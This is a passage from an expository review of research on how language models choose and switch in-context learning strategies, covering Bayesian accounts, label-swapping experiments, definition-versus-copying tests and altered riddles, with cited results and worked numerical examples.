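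Predictions get worse at first for the same reason as in the urn example, where a longer context made the memorizing predictor more certain of the wrong urn. As the context grows, retrieval moves from something close to the average of all the training chains to the single most similar one. Even that chain is usually further from a new chain than the average is, because two matrices of ten rows of ten probabilities can differ in a great many ways.

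In another test, the researchers shuffled the context and compared the network's predictions with the original chain. With a short context, the network mostly used single-state retrieval, which doesn't depend on the order of the states. It still found roughly the right chain, and its predictions improved as the context grew. With a longer context, the network switched to pair inference, which estimated the wrong moves from the shuffled sequence. Predictions then stopped improving and became slightly worse.

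The researchers identified these switches by comparing the network's errors with those of the four strategies at different context lengths, which is less direct than the tests on circuits. A single strategy can also give different answers as the context grows. For example, the memorizing predictor's estimate for red rises from 0.68 to 0.80. A changed answer is therefore evidence of a switch only if no single strategy accounts for both answers.

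Wurgaft and colleagues' formula can't describe a switch of this kind, because it calculates the two predictors' shares from the length of training and the number of tasks, which makes them the same for every context. They leave switches within a context to future work. Real networks may be more flexible than a fixed mixture. Park and colleagues' networks did slightly better on new chains than the weighted sum predicted, and they suggest that some circuit might activate retrieval mainly for familiar sequences.

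The content of the context matters as well as its length. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) gave small transformers examples of a linear function followed by examples of a quadratic one. The more linear examples came first, the worse the predictions for the quadratic function. Further quadratic examples reduced the error, but each additional one helped less. The order of training tasks also mattered. Networks recovered fastest when they had been trained on one function type after another, with the quadratic type included, and were least robust when they had been trained on the types in random order. The errors show that earlier examples still affected the predictions, but not whether the network was using the wrong strategy or applying the right one to misleading data.

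Park and colleagues also tried their task on Llama 3.1, a family of large language models from Meta, by writing the states as digits. Without any hint about how the sequence was generated, the models' accuracy fell between that of single-state inference and that of pair inference, and the larger models did better. Explaining in the prompt that the sequence came from a Markov process considerably improved the 70-billion-weight model's predictions. So an explanation in the prompt can change how well a large model uses the rest of its context, although the experiment didn't show which strategies the models used.

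## How does a prompt decide which strategy is used?

The most common explanation of how a prompt can make a trained model switch strategies is that the context serves as evidence about which task the prompt involves. The model's answer is then an average over the candidate tasks, with the most weight on those that best fit the context. Researchers call this the Bayesian account of in-context learning because Bayes' rule determines how much weight each task gets.

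### The context as evidence

Xie and colleagues set out the account in 2022, imagining training text in which each document comes from one of many hidden Markov models. (A hidden Markov model is a Markov chain in which a reader sees the words that the states produce but not the states themselves.) To predict the next word well, a network has to infer from the earlier words which hidden Markov model produced them. Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor trained on such text can learn from demonstrations by the same kind of inference, provided that the hidden Markov models are distinct enough and meet some other conditions. The proof doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in natural language, as *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out.

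The general form of the account is a weighted sum:

> probability of an answer = sum over all tasks of (probability of the answer under that task) × (probability of the task, given the context)

The memorizing predictor in the urn example works exactly like this, with the training urns as its tasks. If there are only two candidate tasks, A and B, Bayes' rule can be written with odds:

> posterior odds of A against B = prior odds × likelihood ratio

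The prior odds measure how much more probable A was than B before the demonstrations, and the likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the demonstrations are under A than under B.

In the film reviews with swapped labels, suppose swapped labelling is a thousand times rarer than ordinary labelling in the training text, so the prior odds of the swapped task are 1 to 1,000. Suppose also that people sometimes make mistakes, so a swapped label has a probability of 0.9 under the swapped task and 0.1 under the ordinary one. Each swapped demonstration then multiplies the odds by nine.

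| Swapped demonstrations | Odds of swapped against ordinary | Probability of the swapped task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 81 to 1,000 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 729 to 1,000 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 6,561 to 1,000 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 59,049 to 1,000 | 0.98 |

After three demonstrations, the model would label a favourable review "negative" with a probability of 0.42 × 0.9 + 0.58 × 0.1, or about 0.44. A fourth demonstration would make "negative" the more likely answer.

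A demonstration changes the odds only if its label is more likely under one candidate task than another. If a review is so mixed that both labels are equally likely under either task, its likelihood ratio is 1, and even a hundred such reviews would leave the model's prior unchanged.

Training favours this behaviour because, as with the memorizing predictor, no other method has a lower average loss on the training tasks, as long as the prior matches how often they occur. A real network only approximates this ideal. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) derives upper limits on the error in this approximation from the number and length of the training prompts. Even a perfectly trained network would make errors, because a short context leaves some uncertainty about the task.

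### Gradual evidence, sudden change

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested a version of this account on large models in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, which they revised in March 2026. They worked with the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication into a sum:

> log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

In the film example, the log-odds start at −6.9 and each demonstration adds 2.2. An ideal Bayesian predictor would keep adding the same amount for each independent demonstration. But earlier experiments on language models had found that each further example helps less than the one before, following a power law. Bigelow and colleagues therefore made the evidence from the *n*-th example proportional to *n*^(−*α*), where *α* is between 0 and 1. Adding this up over *N* examples gives a total roughly proportional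 to *N*^(1−*α*):

> log-odds = *b* + *γ* × *N*^(1−*α*)
>
> probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Here *b* is the log prior odds and *γ* sets the strength of the evidence. In an invented case with *b* = −6, *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.5, the evidence equals the square root of the number of examples.

| Examples | Evidence | Log-odds | Probability of the new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.002 |
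| 4 | 2 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 36 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 8 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 10 | 4 | 0.98 |

Evidence accumulates more and more slowly as examples are added, but behaviour changes slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. This S-curve comes from converting log-odds to probabilities. Two units of evidence raise the probability by less than 0.02 if the log-odds start at −6, but by 0.38 if they start at −2. Testing this model with up to four examples would therefore show almost no sign of the later change.

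The two behaviours are equally likely when the log-odds reach zero, which happens at *N* = (−*b*/*γ*)^(1/(1−*α*)), or 36 examples here. This number is sensitive to the prior. It would be 25 with *b* = −5 and 49 with *b* = −7.

In the main experiments, each demonstration contained a question about whether the model would say a given statement, followed by the "Yes" or "No" that a certain persona would give, such as one who believed that life has no meaning. The persona answered "Yes" to half the statements and "No" to the other half, so always saying "Yes" would have been right only half the time. Prompts had up to 128 demonstrations, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 random prompts for each setting.

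They also changed the model's internal state directly with activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the state at one layer to push the model towards some behaviour. In their theory, this changes the prior, so steering with strength *m* adds *a* × *m* to the log-odds. As the theory predicts, steering towards a persona reduced the number of demonstrations needed, and steering away increased it.

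With *a*, *b*, *γ* and *α* fitted to the data, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the held-out behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over five personas. Predicted and actual crossover points correlated at 0.97. In a separate test, the researchers permuted the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" on sentences from financial news. The model needed many more demonstrations than for the personas, but the correlation was still 0.96. It was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model already tended to express, such as an interest in science.

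The researchers held out only steering strengths, so the fitted data included every prompt length. These correlations therefore don't show that testing a model on short prompts would predict its behaviour on long ones. They are also less impressive because a high correlation is fairly easy to get when behaviour rises smoothly from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

The formula describes averages, and the researchers report that it fits these better than it fits the raw data. The average would still be a smooth S-curve if individual prompts changed the model's behaviour abruptly but at different numbers of examples. Very strong steering broke the pattern altogether, and answers approached an even split between "Yes" and "No".

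On this account, the model runs the same calculation before and after the crossover, and the only difference is which candidate has the higher probability. A strategy switch therefore doesn't require a separate mechanism that turns one strategy off and another on.

### Recognizing a known task or learning a new one

A fixed list of known tasks can't explain how a model learns a task that isn't on the list. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, extend the account by assuming that training tasks come in groups. Their tasks are linear functions. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input *x* with an output *y*, which is *x* multiplied by the task's slope, plus noise. One group of tasks might have slopes close to 1 and another slopes close to −1. The groups can also differ in their typical inputs.

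When examples arrive, Bayes' rule updates the groups in two ways. Re-weighting raises the probability of the groups that fit the examples better. Shifting moves the centre of each group towards the slope that the examples suggest. The prediction uses the average of the shifted centres, weighted by the new probabilities.

A small invented case shows why the two happen at different speeds. Two groups, centred on 1 and −1, are equally likely at first. Slopes within a group have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Every input is 1, and the examples have a slope of 0.6. After *k* examples, the centre of the first group is:

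> (1 + 0.01 × *k* × 0.6) / (1 + 0.01 × *k*)

After five examples, the first group has a probability above 99%, but its centre has moved only from 1 to 0.98. The centre reaches 0.80 after 100 examples and 0.64 after 1,000. The model therefore predicts for a long time with a familiar slope close to the right one, and only much later with the slope in the examples. Lin and Lee call the first mode "task retrieval", which other researchers call "task recognition", and the second mode "task learning".

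This could explain why, in the original GPT-3 tests, accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, fell from 76.2% with no examples to 72.5% with one, then rose to 86.4% with several. Lin and Lee suggest that a few examples can make a model retrieve the wrong task, and that more examples then correct the mistake. They prove that this happens in their linear setting if the groups are tight enough and the most misleading group predicts worse than the model would with no examples. In one simulation, the misleading group's probability kept rising up to 32 examples, and the error fell only once shifting became the stronger effect.

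They also give an example from GPT-3.5. The prompt contained the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, followed by the same question about a banana. The model should have translated the second question, but it answered in Korean that bananas are yellow. The inputs were questions, which usually call for answers. The GPT-3 result has another possible explanation, though. Xie and colleagues suggested that the unusual format of a few-shot prompt distracts the model at first, and we can't tell from the accuracy figures alone which explanation is right.

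In 2022, Min and colleagues found that random labels barely reduced accuracy with up to 32 demonstrations, presumably because the inputs were enough for the model to recognize the task. Lin and Lee's theory also made a new prediction, that with enough wrongly labeled demonstrations, task learning would take over and the model would start to fit the wrong labels.

They tested this on GPT-4 with addition problems whose answers they had altered by a consistent rule. The table shows how often the model's answer differed from the ordinary sum and from the altered one.

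| Demonstrations | Error against ordinary addition | Error against the altered rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 36.2% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 33.9% | 95.9% |
| 4 | 49.3% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 79.3% | 24.4% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 16.8% |

The first two demonstrations made GPT-4 more likely to use ordinary addition, even though their answers were wrong under ordinary addition. With further demonstrations, it increasingly followed the altered rule. Smaller models given random labels also began to make more errors when the prompts were longer than those Min and colleagues had tried.

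The prediction came before the experiment, which is evidence for the theory. But the theory predicted only that errors would fall and then rise, not that GPT-4's errors would start rising after two examples. Its proofs concern an optimal predictor on linear functions with noiseless examples. Any other account in which a model first recognizes a task and later fits its demonstrations would predict the same curve.

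### Testing the data, or testing the algorithms

A network could also choose a strategy without calculating the probability of any task. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a transformer could choose between learning algorithms, and proves that weights exist that implement each one.

In the first mechanism, which the researchers call pre-ICL testing, the network examines the data before choosing a method. For example, a network may have to handle both regression, where the outputs can be any number, and classification, where they are always 0 or 1. A single attention layer can calculate what share of the outputs are 0 or 1. Later layers use this share to choose between logistic regression, a standard method for two-way classification, and ordinary linear regression.

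In the second, post-ICL validation, the network divides the demonstrations into two parts, runs several algorithms on the first part and measures each one's error on the second. Then it answers using the algorithm with the smallest error, or a blend of those with errors close to the smallest. Given the algorithms' predictions, three layers are enough for the comparison.

Bai and colleagues applied this second method to regression data with different amounts of noise. Ridge regression works best on noisy data when it shrinks its estimated weights more than it would for clean data, so no single setting suits both. A transformer that validates several settings can come close to the lowest possible error at every noise level, and it gets closer as the number of examples grows.

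These proofs show what a transformer can do with the right weights, but not that training finds those weights, and they use a slightly different form of attention from the standard one. In experiments with ordinary transformers, a single network trained on a mixture of two noise levels came close to the best possible predictor for each. Networks trained on one noise level did well only on that level. A trained network can therefore behave as if it selects an algorithm, but these results don't show how it does so.

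The result also complicates the Bayesian account, because a network whose predictions are close to Bayesian may be doing something other than Bayesian inference. For the mixed-noise data, the exact Bayesian solution is an average of several ridge regressions, with weights that depend on the data in a complicated way. The validation method gives nearly the same answers without computing those weights.

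### Several tasks at once

If the answer is a weighted sum over tasks, a prompt that mixes demonstrations of different tasks should give several answers a substantial probability. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) found this in GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B. In one test, the prompt contained addition demonstrations in random order, 20 each with the sum written in digits, English, French and Spanish. On one such prompt, Llama-3 assigned probabilities of 0.52, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22 to the four versions of the correct sum.

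An even split would have been 0.25 each, so the models didn't simply reproduce the proportions in the prompt. Llama-3 tended to prefer digits, while Qwen preferred English. When the tasks were to name a country's capital, name its continent or write the country's name in capital letters, GPT-3.5 strongly preferred naming the capital. The account can treat such preferences as priors, but it didn't predict them. Within the Qwen family, larger models generally had more of the correct answers among their most likely outputs, and their probabilities were closer to the proportions in the prompt.

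Xiong and colleagues also trained a small network to return the character at a given position in a list of eight characters. Each training prompt used only one position. When they later mixed demonstrations of two positions in the same prompt, the network split its probability between the two answers roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations for each position.

The researchers take their results as support for the Bayesian account, but this proportional split doesn't fit it easily. Every training prompt contained a single task, so a Bayesian predictor should treat the whole prompt as one task and the exceptions as mistakes. If each demonstration changed the odds by a factor of nine, as in the film example, 12 demonstrations of one task and 8 of another would give odds of 9⁴, or 6,561, to 1 in favour of the first. A network that splits its probability 60 to 40 behaves as though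 each example could come from a different task, or as though it were copying the method of a randomly chosen demonstration.

The mixture usually disappears once the model starts writing. If the first token of a sum is French, the rest will almost certainly be French too, because that token is now part of the context. Xiong and colleagues call this generation collapse.

### What the account predicts and what it only fits

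Nobody knows a large language model's true prior, so researchers estimate it from the behaviour they want to explain. They estimate the strength of the evidence and the rate at which it diminishes in the same way. With all three free to vary, a Bayesian formula can fit most S-shaped curves.

A fairer test is to compare a Bayesian formula with formulas that have no Bayesian basis. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) did this in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, using curves that relate the number of demonstrations to the probability of the correct answer. Their formula follows from Bayes' rule, with an added constant for how much the model learns from each demonstration. The alternatives were two kinds of power law and a logistic curve. The researchers first trained small networks on text from five hidden Markov models, as in Xie and colleagues' work, and then tested seven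 existing models with 1 to 405 billion weights. The table gives each formula's average error, relative to the size of the values it was fitted to.

| Formula | Small networks, all data | Small networks, predicted from the first 5% | Existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |

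The formulas performed about equally well when each could use all the data. The Bayesian one was clearly better only on artificial data, when predicting the rest of the curve from the first 5%. The priors it recovered there were also roughly equal, which was correct because the five processes had been equally common in training. On the existing models, most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning, but don't claim to have proved it.

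### Do language models follow Bayes' rule?

Some predictions of the Bayesian account can be tested without fitting any parameters. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested one in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* It applies to data whose order carries no information, such as coin flips. A Bayesian predictor can't learn anything from data it generated itself. If it generates more flips, adds them to the context and predicts again, its prediction may change in any one run, but the average over many runs must stay the same. This is the martingale property.

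The generalizing predictor from the urn example has this property. After 12 red draws out of 20, it gives red a probability of 13/22. One more draw would change that probability to 14/23 if the draw were red and 13/23 if it weren't. The average is (13/22) × (14/23) + (9/22) × (13/23), which equals the original 13/22.

Falck and colleagues gave models 50 results from a biased coin and had them continue the sequence. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor over 25 further flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but more drifted outside it over 100 flips. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task with invented patients, in which a symptom made a disease more likely. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

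The failures would have practical consequences. Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that has results for half the patients in a trial and uses a language model to simulate the rest. The forecast could then depend on the order in which the model simulates the patients, even though that order should be irrelevant.

However, failures over long sequences are weak evidence against an approximately Bayesian model. If a model had a 1% chance of error at each step, it would make at least one error in 22% of sequences of 25 flips and 63% of sequences of 100. The researchers recognize this and limited the length of their tests because of it. Failures on short sequences are therefore more important. The models they tested date from 2023 or earlier, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been trained to follow instructions, which might have changed how they continue a list of random numbers.

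Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian. Models often change their predictions when someone reorders the examples, which an exact Bayesian predictor wouldn't do if the order is irrelevant. But Chlon and colleagues argue that what matters is how much loss this adds. They prove that a model's average excess loss, compared with a Bayesian predictor, consists of the excess that would remain after averaging the model's predictions over every order, plus the loss added by using a single order.

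The total was small in their tests. After 256 coin flips, Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.020 bits per prediction relative to the Bayesian predictor, and the 14-billion-weight version lost 0.011. For scale, a fair coin flip carries one bit of information. These figures include a small adjustment that keeps any outcome from having a probability near zero. On a harder task, continuing pairs of numbers related by a noisy linear function, the 7-billion-weight model lost 0.39 bits after 25 examples and 0.13 after 100.

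The coin result is weak evidence that the models follow Bayes' rule, because after 256 flips a Bayesian prediction is almost the same as the observed share of heads. Short sequences distinguish the two better, and on those the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed share.

Models did worse in other coin-flip tests. In *BayesBench* (2026), models saw 100 flips one at a time in a conversation and predicted the next flip after each. Their predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to one half, while larger ones often gave probabilities near 0 or 1 that the evidence didn't justify. The conversational format may explain the difference from Chlon and colleagues' result. *Position* (2026) argues that both the training data and the prompt's design can cause departures from Bayesian behaviour, so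 a model may be nearly Bayesian in some settings and not in others.

A model can fail completely at a task described in words. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user and then learns which one the user preferred. Over five rounds, the assistant should work out how much the user cares about price, duration, departure time and stops. Gemma-2 9B agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant at close to the chance rate of one third. After fine-tuning on that assistant's recommendations, it agreed 84% of the time. Fine-tuning on the users' true choices, which were the correct answers, raised agreement only to 69%.

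Tsvilodub and colleagues then asked whether the first fine-tuned model used Bayes' rule or only gave similar answers. They could read estimates of the user's preferences from its internal state. Transferring these estimates to the second fine-tuned model improved its recommendations, though not to the level of the first. But the accuracy of the estimates in a given conversation didn't predict how closely the model's choices matched the Bayesian ones.

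## Which strategies do large language models use, and what makes them switch?

Bayes' rule describes how the evidence in a prompt should shift the balance between two tasks, but not which features of the prompt a large language model uses as evidence. To find out, researchers change one feature of a prompt and see whether the model's strategy changes.

### Swapped and meaningless labels

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* ran an early swapped-label test on five families of models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, using tasks such as judging sentiment and spotting duplicate questions. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per label. The answer key kept the ordinary labels, so a model that followed swapped demonstrations would score below 50%.

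Larger models tended to follow the demonstrations, while smaller ones kept to their prior knowledge. When every label in the demonstrations was swapped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, whereas small models' accuracy hardly changed. Size did not fully predict a model's behaviour, though. The accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, fell only to about 50%, and the researchers counted it as small because it behaved like the small ones.

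They also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so that a model could succeed only by learning the mapping from the demonstrations. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM did no better than guessing at 8 billion and 62 billion weights, but scored well above chance at 540 billion.

Further training also changed the results for Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on tasks phrased as instructions. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM model beat the smallest PaLM model by 9.6 percentage points. But with all the labels swapped, no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance, while PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. The fine-tuning apparently improved the models' use of demonstrations but strengthened their reliance on prior knowledge even more.

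### Copying an example or applying a definition

Yang and colleagues used made-up words to tell whether a model is applying a rule or copying a similar example, which swapped labels alone don't show. A model that applies the definitions answers *wug-or-nak*, and one that copies answers *wug-or-um*. The table shows seven of their 17 models. The second column is the copied answer's share of the two answers' combined probability.

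| Model | Share of the copied answer | Correct form ranked first of four | Correct form written without choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 80% | 7% | 3% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 73% | 12% | 5% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 58% | 11% | 1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 50% | 34% | 6% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 16% | 79% | 33% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9% | 86% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 100% | 93% |

Size doesn't explain which models copy, since Pythia 12B mostly copied and Qwen3 1.7B mostly didn't. Ranking the correct answer first is also easier than writing it. OLMo-2 13B ranked the correct form first on 79% of prompts but wrote it on only 33%, and most of its incorrect attempts stopped after one ending.

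To find out which part of the prompt determined the answer, the researchers blocked each model's attention to selected words at the point where it had to answer. Pythia 2.8B normally made the copied answer about 8 times as probable as the correct one. Blocking the ending of the closest example made the correct answer about 13 times as probable as the copied one. For Qwen3 8B, the important word was the one that named the requested value, such as "many". The model normally made the correct answer several thousand times as probable as the copied one, but blocking that word made the copied answer more than four times as probable as the correct one.

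Blocking unrelated lines had little effect on either model, so one responds mainly to a similar example and the other to what the question asks for. Qwen3 8B can also be made to copy, at least when it can't use the word that indicates which ending is wanted.

### The order in which these abilities appear

Yang and colleagues used published versions of OLMo-2 7B, saved at many points in its training, to trace how it came to apply the definitions. They recorded when each ability passed a fixed threshold.

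| Ability | Tokens of training text |
|---|---|
| Repeats the new word, such as *wug*, in its answer | 11 billion |
| Gives the right ending for the first feature alone | 76 billion |
| Writes combinations that the prompt has already shown | 224 billion |
| Gives the right ending for the second feature alone | 338 billion |
| Depends more on the requested value than on the closest example | 336 to 630 billion |
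| Ranks the missing combination first more often than chance | about 1,460 billion |
| Writes the missing combination without choices on 15% of prompts | about 3,590 billion |

Accuracy rose long after the change of cue. When the requested value first became the stronger influence, the model gave the two answers similar probabilities and its accuracy was still below the chance level of 25%, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

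This order does not always hold. Yang and colleagues examined sixteen other series of saved models. Only four clearly exceeded the accuracy threshold by the end, and two of those, OLMo-3 and Comma, met every criterion for the same order. When short codes replaced the word endings, OLMo-2 7B wrote the missing combination slightly before ranking it first, and long before it could reliably write the combinations shown in the prompt. When the researchers fine-tuned a model directly on the task, the change of cue and the rise in accuracy happened at the same time, or accuracy rose first.

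### What kind of training changes the strategy

The researchers then tried to turn a model that copies into one that applies definitions. They continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, on a billion tokens of text. Adding real passages that define a term and later use it made no difference.

Artificial documents had a much larger effect. Each one contained definitions of some endings, questions asking for combinations, and the answers, using words and endings that didn't appear in the test. When these documents made up 3% of the training text, the copied answer's share fell from 82% to nearly zero within 50 million tokens. By then the model wrote the correct form on 56% of prompts, and by the end of training it almost always did. Its predictions of ordinary text were practically unchanged.

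In an experiment with a smaller model, documents that asked only for combinations they had already shown with another word worked as well as documents that asked for missing combinations. This suggests that the model did not have to practise forming missing combinations. Both kinds of document repeatedly require the model to use temporary definitions to answer a question.

The new skill didn't carry over to other tasks. After similar training, five models with 7 or 8 billion weights got perfect or near-perfect scores on the made-up words, but none improved on both of two other tests that require combining rules, and some got worse.

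A different kind of practice had nearly the opposite result. A language model rewrote real documents as short exercises that each defined a label, term or rule and asked a question that could be answered only from that definition. Fine-tuning SmolLM2-1.7B on these exercises improved its classification with made-up labels by 17.6 percentage points on a set of questions to sort by type, and by 3.7 to 17.2 points on two other datasets. It also did better when the researchers swapped the labels, as in the 2023 experiments. But on the made-up words, it copied as much as before.

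Following a relabelled task and combining two definitions are therefore separate skills, at least in small models, and success at one is poor evidence of success at the other. The training experiments used models with up to 8 billion weights, and the largest of the 17 models had 13 billion, so the skills might not be separate in the largest language models.

### Riddles without the trick

A problem's form can also affect how a model tries to solve it. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested this with 30 familiar riddles and 30 altered versions. One riddle asks how a cowboy can arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version the cowboy leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The researchers call the altered versions "riddle riddles" because they look like riddles but need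 only a literal reading.

The study gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each of the 60 items ten times. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Extended reasoning, in which a model writes out its working at length before it answers, was off for all nine. Another model graded the responses and classified each as inventive (relying on a trick or an unusual interpretation) or literal. A hundred adults also answered six items each.

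| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models' accuracy | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People's accuracy | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Models' use of an inventive reading | 82.7% | 49.7% |
| People's use of an inventive reading | 63.3% | 11.6% |

People often missed the trick in genuine riddles, while models often invented one in riddles altered to have none. Of the models' wrong answers to these altered riddles, 90.8% used an inventive reading. Still, changing a few words reduced the models' use of inventive readings by 33 percentage points, compared with 52 for people, so the models weren't responding only to the riddle form.

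One likely reason is that models recall the original riddle. To test this, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and asked for the rest word for word. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version.

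A model can recall a riddle without giving its familiar answer, however. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized the same number of riddles by this measure, but Claude got 34.6% of the altered versions right and Gemini got 86.0%. The researchers estimated statistically that Gemini used an inventive reading on only about 3% of altered riddles, compared with 78% for Claude. The study doesn't establish why Gemini differed.

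The models' answers may not really be mistakes. Few people would ask how someone could arrive on Sunday, stay a night and leave on Monday unless they had misremembered a riddle. A model that has mostly seen such questions with a trick might reasonably look for one. Fascendini and colleagues consider this and reply that, even if so, the models don't check whether the content calls for a trick. I think that is too strong, given how often the models did change their reading and how well Gemini did. But it's fair to conclude that for most of the models, a familiar form often outweighed a plain change in content.

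### Does extended reasoning solve the problem?

The prompt in the riddle study gave the models almost no opportunity to reason before answering. A model that could first write out its reasoning might notice that Monday follows Sunday and abandon the idea that the question is a trick.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) provides the closest direct comparison, testing models with and without extended reasoning on 100 short questions that invite a wrong answer. In one question, a user returning a rental car asks whether to walk or drive to the agency just across the street. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to get there too. Extended reasoning raised accuracy from 70.7% to 74.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 77.3% to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

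These small overall gains combined larger gains and losses in individual categories. Claude improved by 33 points on questions about social intentions and got worse by 20 on questions that depend on what a phrase refers to. Tang suggests that longer reasoning sometimes leads a model to abandon a correct first answer. But each category had only five questions, so 20 points is a single question, and the overall gain is about three questions.

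In other tests with altered puzzles, models also gave familiar solutions that didn't fit. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) used 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and reports that models often gave the stock solution even though it no longer applied. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) included a reversed version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing one, and the contestant does better to switch to the remaining door. In the reversed version, switching is worse, but several models still recommended it. In the wider comparison of classic and reworded problems, models without active step-by-step reasoning did worst, but they also differed from the other models in other ways, so the lack of reasoning may not have been the cause.

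Models can lose credit on an altered puzzle even with extended reasoning. One item in *GIM* (2026), a broad test of reasoning, changes the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river by adding weights and a dove that provides lift. Four leading models, each at its highest reasoning setting, earned an average of 80% of the available credit on this item.

More recent models make few errors on simple questions in general. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in late 2026 on questions that are easy for people but that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Each question came in four versions, with changes to details such as names or layout, and the same five models had an average 86% chance of answering all four versions correctly four times each.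 Most of the wrong answers involved images, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did with text. Because all four versions call for the same kind of solution, these results don't show whether the models would change method when they should, but they do make it risky to assume that the riddle results still hold for the newest models.

### Changing method as a problem grows

The evidence that models change method suitably is better when the problem isn't a disguised version of a famous one. In *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026), models were given the logical rule and a list of trials, and had to find which two of several variables determined an outcome.

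An equivalent problem is finding which two switches control a lamp. One method, which the researchers call permutation, checks each pair of switches in turn against the trials. The other, elimination, goes through the trials one at a time and rules out every pair that doesn't fit. Permutation is manageable with three switches, which form only three pairs, but 16 switches form 120 pairs.

How well elimination works depends on the rule. Suppose that eight of the 16 switches are up and the lamp is on:

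| Rule | Pairs that remain after this trial |
|---|---|
| The lamp is on if both switches are up (AND) | 28 of 120 |
| The lamp is on if exactly one of the two is up (XOR) | 64 of 120 |

A trial like this rules out most pairs under AND but fewer than half under XOR. Saving effort is therefore a stronger reason to use elimination with AND, especially when there are many switches.

The models' choices largely followed this pattern. Hu and colleagues gave 3,000 problems, with 3 to 16 variables, to two models from DeepSeek and two from the Qwen3 family. All four mostly used permutation on the smallest problems and shifted towards elimination as the number of variables grew. For XOR and its opposite, XNOR, the DeepSeek models shifted less towards elimination, and the Qwen models hardly used it. Nobody told the models which method to use or rewarded them for saving effort.

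Each pair had a reasoning model, trained to write out extended reasoning before it answers, and an ordinary model. Both kinds changed method. DeepSeek's reasoning model was nearly perfect throughout, while its ordinary counterpart got worse on XOR and XNOR as the number of variables grew. When the researchers told the ordinary model to give only the answer, its accuracy soon collapsed.

Hu and colleagues interpret the change of method as a sign that models weigh a method's benefit against the effort it takes. That may be right, but they didn't make the models solve the same problems by the other method, so we don't know how much effort the switch saved. Another possible explanation is that the models learned from their training text that long lists of variables usually go with elimination and XOR problems with checking pairs. Problem size and the number of trials together explained only a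 modest part of the variation in method. The classifications of method are also imperfect. Another language model made them from the written reasoning, and they matched human judgements on 86% of a sample.

### When worked examples make reasoning models worse

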